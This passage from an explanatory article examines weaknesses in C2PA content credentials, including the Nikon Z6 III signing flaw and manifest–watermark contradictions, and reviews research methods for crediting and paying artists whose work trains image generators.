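The researchers also found conforming tools that gave opposite results for the same image, and some that differed on whether AI had made it. They blame missing information, such as the specification's version number, and rules that allow too much variation between tools. They also criticise the conformance programme for relying largely on companies' own reports, without examining how a product works or reading its code.

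The last problem is the exclusion range, the part of a file that the hash skips. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's GPS location there. The researchers changed the location in a signed photo, and a conforming checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. Adobe had reported that the Pixel 10 reached the conformance programme's highest security tier, so a high rating evidently does not mean the signature covers everything a reader sees.

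### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon aimed its Authenticity Service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. The service reached the Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, in a software update that let the camera sign photos with C2PA records. Nikon confirmed a technical problem on 4 September and then suspended the service.

The photographer Adam Horshack found that his camera would sign a picture taken by a camera without a certificate. In the following weeks he got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signature identified the image as a photograph from a certified Nikon.

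The flaw also affects attribution. A signed original was supposed to help someone like Dan Taylor prove that he took his fisheye shot at the Web Summit. If a camera can sign pictures it did not take, someone who copied the shot might also be able to produce a signed "original", though it would lack the parts of the frame that Taylor never published.

Suspending the service prevented new users from installing certificates, but photographers who already had one could keep signing images until they next connected the camera to Nikon's cloud service. In September Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that credentials on the affected images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Revoking the certificates was necessary, but it also cancelled the credentials on photos that customers had taken and signed honestly.

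The revocation had little effect on what readers saw. C2PA's software could check for revoked certificates, but PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images correctly failed it. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

Golaszewski and colleagues later put the signed AI image through two conforming tools. Adobe's Inspect page reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so even Verifieddit's users would not have learned why the signature was invalid. The researchers write that they ran this test more than six months after the revocation. That fits Nikon's September announcement but not the November revocation date they give, which was less than six months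 before they published.

### C2PA's answer and the later versions

C2PA's paper came out in September 2025, so it responds to earlier critics, but it covers much of the same ground. In it, C2PA defends its certificates as a technology used for more than 30 years. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is "battle tested" but object to how C2PA has combined the components.

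C2PA also separates its specification from the products that use it. A product that implements the specification badly will give bad results, and C2PA set up the conformance programme to deal with this. This defence works for tools that break the specification's rules, but not for tools that skip a revocation check, because that check is optional.

C2PA recommends that signing software store the certificate's revocation status in the manifest, to show that the certificate had not been revoked when the software signed the picture. This stored status cannot warn readers about a problem discovered later, as happened with photos that Nikon's customers had already signed. C2PA lets software add the status later, but someone has to do it, and copies already in circulation will not change.

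Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Young and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, note that version 2.3 also lets a device that signs offline get a certificate reflecting how secure the device is. Makers of checking tools could then choose to mark records from poorly protected cameras as weaker evidence.

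### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A record can mislead without a stolen key or a faulty camera. Nemecek and colleagues studied what they call the Integrity Clash, in which a picture's manifest describes human work while its watermark identifies it as AI-generated. Each passes its own check, because software that reads the manifest normally ignores the watermark and vice versa.

They tested this on the 500 AI-generated images from their screenshot simulation, giving the watermarked images two different manifests. One named the generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The other described an edit in a photo program and left out the AI origin, which C2PA does not require signers to disclose.

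The researchers submitted one image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site in three forms. The site found no credentials in the version without a manifest. For the version with the honest manifest, it identified the image as AI-generated and named the model. For the version with the misleading manifest, it showed a human edit and did not mention AI. The site warned that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A trusted certificate would have removed that warning and left the contradiction in place.

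Their remedy is to read both signals and compare them:

| Manifest | AI watermark | Result of the joint check | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---:|
| None | Not found | No evidence either way | 500 |
| None | Found | AI-made, with no stated history | 500 |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The records agree | 500 |
| Valid, omits AI | Found | Contradiction | 2,000 |
| Valid | Not found | Accept the manifest | 0 |

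The check classified all 3,500 images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, lightly cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. But the researchers had chosen each image's manifest and watermark, and the check sorts images by those same two features, so it could fail only if the software misread one of them. PixelSeal is a strong watermark, and it survived all three kinds of damage.

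The last row of the table matters most to artists. An honest illustrator's drawing normally has a valid manifest and no AI watermark, and the study included no such images. If a detector wrongly found a watermark in the drawing, that result would contradict the manifest. A detector that made this mistake as often as TrustMark's decoder did in single readings would cast doubt on 21 to 44 of every 1,000 honest drawings. PixelSeal made no such mistakes on the study's 500 unmarked images, but those were all AI-generated, and the software had been given the message to look for.

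The study also used only one watermark and did not test the systems that social networks run on uploads, which may make further checks. A contradiction between two signals also doesn't show which one is wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising, so people can also be mistaken about whether their images were edited with AI.

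If someone fed an artist's illustration to an image generator and signed the result as their own edit, even a perfect joint check would not identify the artist, though it could reveal that AI was involved.

### Combining the signals

A fingerprint can provide a third piece of evidence, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found that attackers can evade fingerprints, and that the best copy detectors are also the easiest to force into a false match. A service that chooses the fingerprint that best finds ordinary damaged copies may therefore choose one that is easier to use against an artist.

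Young and colleagues counted 60 possible sets of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint, and judged that 20 of them justify high confidence. In all 20, either the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. They advise showing the public only high-confidence results, which would limit checking tools to these two situations, although a tool could show weaker results if it marked them clearly.

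This is a sensible way to avoid misleading the public, but it excludes most of the copies an artist needs help with. A screenshot has a new hash, so even if its watermark leads to her manifest, the result counts as low confidence. The second route works only when a site has removed the manifest and left the rest of the protected data unchanged. Most social networks resize or recompress pictures, so it would rarely apply.

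The order of the checks can also hide conflicting records. In Microsoft's scheme, a tool that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash can stop there, without reading the watermark or computing a fingerprint. The thief's signed copy of the illustration passes this first check. If the artist's watermark is still in the pixels, it could lead to her earlier record, but a tool that stopped at the manifest would not read it. That tool would also miss the Integrity Clash. A tool meant to protect artists should therefore look for other records even when the first one is valid, and show any that conflict with it.

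Some of the other recommendations would help artists more directly. Young and colleagues want checking sites to show which part of a picture someone edited, along with thumbnails of the earlier versions. If an artist used an AI tool to remove a smudge from a scanned drawing, viewers who saw only an "AI" label might think she hadn't drawn it. A small highlighted area beside the original scan would show them what she had changed. Young and colleagues also want social networks to let users download the full manifest, and C2PA to update its trust lists after security incidents.

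That last recommendation brings Microsoft close to its critics. Young and colleagues acknowledge that even a high-confidence check can fail if the list of trusted signers is out of date, and that cameras without secure hardware to protect their keys can't support high-confidence results when they sign offline. The Nikon case shows that the list alone is not enough, because checking tools also have to act on revocations. They differ mainly on what to do in the meantime. Microsoft wants companies to adopt the technology while improving it, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues consider it promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

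The critics have the stronger case where a mistake would do serious harm, because they found weaknesses in tools that people already use. A publisher about to pay for a licence, or a court deciding who drew a picture, should ask for further evidence, such as sketches and working files. Less is at stake when crediting an illustrator under a repost, so someone who finds a name in a valid record can treat it as a lead and check the linked account.

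## Crediting artists whose work trained an image generator

In every lookup so far, there was an original to find. However much the second person cropped the artist's illustration, the remaining pixels came from her file. But a picture from an image generator may contain nothing copied from her work, even if the company trained the generator on it.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise to each picture, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. Each mistake slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. Every training picture changes the same weights, which contain no record of which picture changed what. LAION-400M, one widely used training set, has 400 million captioned pictures.

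Generators sometimes reproduce a training image so closely that an ordinary fingerprint search might find the original. But Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, note that the output is typically distinct from any one training image. They say a set of training images influenced a picture if a model retrained from scratch without them could no longer produce it. This definition is precise, but finding the right set directly would mean training a new model for every possible combination of images. The set could also include work by thousands of artists, none of whom contributed much.

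### EKILA: dividing credit by resemblance

*EKILA* (Balan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to pay artists automatically when a generator draws on their work. It starts with a chain of C2PA manifests. The generated image's manifest lists the model as an ingredient, the model's manifest lists the training images, and each training image has its own manifest with the creator's name and cryptocurrency wallet address. The researchers, from the University of Surrey and Adobe, built this chain for a small model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. A reader could start from a single generated digit and find the name and wallet attached to every training image.

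A complete list isn't much use for paying artists, however. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical price of a generated image as 5 to 10 cents. If a company divided 10 cents equally among 400 million training images, an artist with 100 pictures in the set would earn $1 for every 40 million images sold. EKILA therefore pays only for the training images that most resemble the output.

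The software divides the output into 21 patches: the whole image, its four quarters and 16 smaller tiles. It computes a fingerprint for each patch and searches for the nearest patches in the training images. A second network compares each candidate with the output more carefully and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The software ignores candidates that score below 0.7 and divides the credit for the patch among the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed 0.7.

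Suppose somebody generates a picture of a lighthouse, and only two of its patches have matches:

| Training image by | Score, patch 1 | Credit, patch 1 | Score, patch 2 | Credit, patch 2 | Overall share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The illustrator | 0.95 | 71% | 0.75 | 20% | 46% |
| A photographer | 0.80 | 29% | 0.90 | 80% | 54% |
| A painter | 0.65 | 0% | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |

On patch 1 the illustrator has 0.25 left after the subtraction and the photographer has 0.10, so the illustrator gets 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or 71%, of the credit for that patch. EKILA adds up each person's credit across the patches, and dividing the totals by two gives the shares in the last column. If each of them had set a royalty of 10 cents, the illustrator would receive 4.6 cents and the photographer 5.4.

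This formula divides the credit for each patch among the candidates but doesn't measure how much credit they deserve in total. A patch's only candidate would get all the credit whether it scored 0.71 or 0.99. The painter gets nothing, even if the generator learned how to paint stormy light largely from her work. If the training set also contained a thief's copy of the illustrator's drawing, the copy would score the same as the original. The illustrator's credit for patch 1 would then fall from 71% to 42%, and the thief would also get 42%.

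To direct the money, EKILA adds a record of rights. A wallet address in a manifest goes out of date if the artist sells the work, so the manifest can point to an NFT instead. The creator's smart contract holds the NFT and issues separate tokens for particular uses, such as training a generator. An AI company with such a token pays into the contract, which releases the money to the creator as the company uses the work. Each token includes the manifest's identifier to prevent anyone from substituting another picture and collecting the royalties. But someone who mints a stolen drawing with their own manifest could still be paid for it.

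In small tests, Balan and colleagues searched 10 million LAION images for the sources of 40 generated pictures, and a million Adobe Stock images for the sources of 60 more. Paid online workers judged whether each result looked similar to the query. They judged EKILA's first result similar 83% of the time on LAION and 71% on Adobe Stock, compared with 56% and 60% for CLIP, a general-purpose network that many attribution tools use. The second network, whose scores determine the payments, was less impressive. Given one pair of pictures that the workers considered similar and one that they didn't, it scored the similar pair higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

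The LAION queries were also easy, because the researchers built them from product names and the set has many near-identical photos of the same products. More importantly, the workers judged resemblance, and nobody checked whether the matching images had influenced the output. Balan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume resemblance is a good approximation of influence.

### ProMark: marking the training images

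*ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this assumption. The generator's developer sorts the training images into groups, such as one per artist, and gives each group its own 160-bit code. Software adds the code to every image in the group as the same faint watermark, which the generator learns to reproduce along with the artist's subjects and brushwork. A decoder later reads 160 bits from a generated picture and picks the group whose code matches the most bits.

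Generators don't learn this reliably from ordinary training, so the researchers added a second penalty:

```
total penalty = usual training error + 2 × (errors in the recovered bits)
```

Without the second term, accuracy fell from 100% to 2%. An artist therefore can't use ProMark just by watermarking her drawings before she posts them. The developer has to watermark the training images and then train the generator to keep the watermarks. ProMark can't trace what existing generators learned from unmarked pictures.

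When the developer does cooperate, it works well. These are the results with the watermark at 30% of full strength, because the full-strength version left visible blemishes:

| Groups | Number of groups | ProMark | Best similarity method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Artists (WikiArt) | 23 | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| Painting styles (WikiArt) | 28 | 98.1% | 60.8% |
| Stock image templates | 100 | 100% | 99.9% |
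| Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 83.1% | 62.8% |

For this test, the researchers took pictures that the generator had not seen, marked them, added noise, and had the generator restore them. This is easier than making a picture from nothing, and a mark might have survived the noise. To check whether marks were surviving, they used a later ImageNet model and gave it pictures that had no mark or another group's mark. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to about 94%, so the generator was adding the marks itself. When the generator made 10,000 new pictures with the weaker watermark, the decoder identified the right group for 87%, compared with 50% for the best similarity method.

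The largest test had 65,536 groups of 24 stock images each. Accuracy was 82%, far above the roughly 1 in 65,000 expected from guessing, but this would still credit the wrong group for nearly one picture in five. Although a 160-bit code could in principle distinguish far more groups, the decoder confused the marks more often as their number grew.

Asnani and colleagues call their method causal because they take the mark to show that the generator relied on the group. The mark certainly shows that the generator associates the picture with that group, which similarity search can't establish, but the picture might have looked the same without the group. If two illustrators draw foxes in much the same way, the generator might put the first one's mark on a fox that it could have drawn equally well from the second one's work.

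### Does resemblance measure influence?

Sheng-Yu Wang of Carnegie Mellon University is the first author of several studies that test this. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) uses generated pictures with a known source. The researchers further trained Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on one photo of an object or a few pictures in one style. Those pictures certainly contributed to the results, though others may have too. The researchers made more than 18,000 versions of the model this way and generated over 4 million images. They then mixed the added training pictures with a million others from LAION and tested whether similarity searches would rank them in the top ten.

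Untuned networks found between 19% and 55% of the source pictures for objects, but only 17% to 23% for artistic styles. Guessing would have found about 0.001%, so resemblance does help identify sources, but it usually missed the pictures used to train the generator on a style. SSCD, which recognised cropped copies very well, did poorly here because a new picture in an artist's style may share no outline or object with anything the artist drew. More surprisingly, a network designed to compare styles did worse than general-purpose ones, even on styles.

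The 2025 study used the stricter test of retraining without the supposed sources. The researchers started with a model trained on about 100,000 photographs and 110 pictures it had generated. For each picture and each method, they removed the 500 photographs that the method ranked as most influential, trained a new model from scratch, and measured how much worse it was at reconstructing the picture:

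| Method | Basis for the ranking | Time per picture | Increase in error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | none | | 3.51 |
| CLIP | visual similarity | 0.01 seconds | 4.18 |
| DINO | visual similarity | 0.01 seconds | 4.76 |
| Tuned search | similarity, trained to imitate AbU+ | 0.02 seconds | 5.28 |
| D-TRAK | estimated effect on the weights | 47 seconds | 5.44 |
| AbU+ | unlearning | 2.3 hours | 5.83 |

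AbU+ improves on the method from the 2024 study. It changes the model just enough to make it forget the generated picture, then checks which training images the model has also become worse at reconstructing. Generating the picture takes only about 21 seconds, so AbU+ would be far too slow for a company that charges 10 cents a picture.

Removing random photographs raises the error to 3.51, so a method's effect is measured by the excess over that figure. The excess is 2.32 for AbU+, 1.25 for DINO and 0.67 for CLIP. DINO therefore had a little over half the effect of AbU+, the best method, and CLIP had less than a third. The tuned search had about three quarters of AbU+'s effect and was still fast enough to run on every picture.

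This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to pay artists per image, but it has limits. The model was trained on photographs and was tiny by commercial standards. Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so for that model Wang and colleagues could check only whether the tuned search agreed with AbU+, not whether either was right. The tuned search also gives only a ranking. It can place the illustrator first and the photographer second, but it can't show whether the illustrator deserves 90% of the royalty or 51%.

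An artist would usually care more about her whole body of work than about individual pictures. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which artistic style in the training data mattered most to a generated picture. It does this without retraining, by making the full model unlearn one style at a time. To test the method, Murata, Takida and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on 60 styles, then repeated the training 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. For each of 320 generated pictures, they counted the style whose absence mattered most as the right answer. GUDA found that style for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for CLIP.

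GUDA was the best method in that test, but it still identified the wrong style more than half the time. The 2024 unlearning method was right only 4.7% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing among 16 styles. Its improved version had done well on photographs, so a good score on one kind of attribution evidently doesn't carry over to another.

### Building a generator that can leave an artist out

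The same Sony researchers later tried to make the experiment exact. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that has a fixed base model and a separate small add-on for each artist, trained only on that artist's pictures. A rule set in advance determines how much of each add-on to use for a given prompt. To find out what a picture would have looked like without the illustrator's work, the company deletes her add-on and generates the picture again. The result is identical to what the company would get if it rebuilt the generator without her work, because her pictures never affected anyone else's add-on.

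The researchers tested this on four invented artists and five invented characters, so that they would know who should get the credit and would not use anyone's work without permission. When asked for a character in a setting that particular artists had covered, the best version drew the right character in a suitable style 64% of the time, compared with 26% for the best earlier design that allowed exact removal. In all 72 removals they tried with each version, the result matched the rebuilt generator bit for bit.

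The guarantee doesn't cover the base model. If the illustrator's drawings were used to train it, deleting her add-on won't remove their influence, and the company can't convert an existing generator to this design. Dai and Gifford titled their 2026 paper on the subject *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. According to Murata and colleagues, Dai and Gifford train many models on different parts of the data and exclude an artist by dropping the models trained on her work.

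Exact removal also exposed a problem with the definition of influence. The researchers added near-duplicates of two characters. Removing either version of a character left that character in the pictures, because the other version could replace it. The character disappeared only when they removed both. If a company paid each artist according to what would change without that artist's work, two illustrators with very similar work could both get nothing.

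The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each one the average amount they add to the payoff. If two illustrators are interchangeable, whoever joins first adds all the value. Each is first in half the orders, so they split the money equally.

An artist can game this calculation by registering under more than one name. If the second illustrator registers half of her drawings under another name, there are three interchangeable contributors, each with a third of the money, and she collects two thirds. *Faithful Group Shapley Value (2025)* calls this a shell company attack and proposes a version of the calculation that resists it. A thief who uploaded copies of someone's drawings from a dozen accounts would benefit in the same way if the registry treated each account as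 a separate artist.

Murata and colleagues varied the rule that divides a prompt between two artists with relevant work. At one setting, both artists got equal credit on average, and at others, more of it went to the artist whose work fitted the prompt better. Every calculation was exact for the generator as configured, so a company could change how much it owed each artist by adjusting a setting, without misreporting anything, and better measurement wouldn't prevent this.

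### Saying yes or no before training

An artist may prefer to say whether companies can train on her work before they do so. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) describes how a website's owner can publish a file, such as robots.txt, to ask particular companies' software to stay away. One file can cover thousands of pictures, but it doesn't apply to copies on other sites.

The artist can also put her choice in the picture's metadata. IPTC has a field for refusing data mining, which covers AI training, but no way to give permission, and leaving the field empty doesn't imply consent. The C2PA assertion can allow or refuse training separately from other uses, and generative AI separately from other kinds of AI or ordinary data analysis. An illustrator could let a museum's software sort her drawings by subject while refusing to let anyone train a generator on them. In version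 2 of the standard, C2PA moved this assertion out of its core specification to the Creator Assertions Working Group, as it did with artists' names.

Because websites strip metadata from images, a research system called DECORAIT stores C2PA consent records on a ledger and finds them by the image's fingerprint. If the lookup misses an artist's refusal, the company training the generator won't know about it. A false match could be worse than a wrong credit, because the company might find another artist's permission and treat it as hers.

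Balan and colleagues argue against relying on ISCC for this purpose because its short codes would produce too many false matches among trillions of files.

Content ARCs (authenticity, rights, compensation) is a proposal to link artists' consent to payment. An illustrator would first sign her drawing with C2PA and register a watermark or fingerprint. She would then choose a standard contract, such as one allowing training for a year for a fee, and publish it in machine-readable form. A ledger would record who held a licence and whether she had withdrawn it. When a developer's software found a copy of the drawing, it would look up the contract, obtain a licence and pay her, either once or each time the generator drew on her work.

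Automatic licensing is meant to make it practical to ask artists before using their work. AI developers argue that they can't negotiate with the owners of billions of files, while artists' groups argue that training should require permission. Automatic licensing would weaken the developers' argument if it worked. But when Balan and colleagues compared seven existing systems with their framework, none covered all of it. EKILA, which all three researchers had helped create, came closest, although its licences were free text that software can't interpret. C2PA provides a common standard for provenance, but they found no equivalent for rights and payment.

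If the illustrator cancels her licence after training, this also changes only the ledger, not the generator's weights. To remove her work's influence, the company would have to retrain the generator, unless the generator had been built from separate add-ons.

Content ARCs relies on contracts and the courts rather than locking the files. A developer can download a picture marked "no training" as easily as any other, and nothing in the picture will reveal that the developer ignored the request. Balan and colleagues describe the signals but don't report which developers check them. *HMARK (2025)* presents a watermark meant to provide evidence after training. Finding the mark in a generator's output is strong evidence that the developer trained on marked images. This would help artists prove a violation, but only for pictures they had marked before the developer collected them.

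### Who gets paid

Some companies avoid the question of consent signals by licensing their training material. Balan and colleagues report that ProRata and Bria, a maker of image generators, say they train on licensed content and pay contributors. Bria shares revenue according to a score for each contributor's influence, both for training and when customers generate images. ProRata pays for each use. The picture agency Getty also says it pays people whose work trained its generator.

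These are the nearest things to working versions of EKILA, but outsiders can't judge how fair they are. Bria and ProRata keep their scoring methods private, and Getty has published little about how it calculates payments. An illustrator who received $3 couldn't check whether she was owed $30. Balan and colleagues don't say how much any of the three has paid, or to how many artists. The blockchain projects in their survey are more open but don't necessarily pay more reliably. Vana, which lets people pool data for AI training, rewarded only the 16 highest-ranked pools in each period.

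How a company should pay artists may depend on how well it can measure their influence. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) concludes that AI music platforms do best to pay royalties when they can attribute outputs precisely to a creator's catalogue, and fixed fees when attribution is noisy. Musicians with very recognisable styles would gain from royalties, but current audio methods are too noisy to track their contribution.

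Image attribution seems to be in a similar state. GUDA identified the wrong style for more than half of its test pictures, so royalties based on it would often go to the wrong people. A fixed fee would pay an influential illustrator no more than one whose drawings made no difference, but the company would only need to know that each illustrator's work was in the training set, which a licence can establish.
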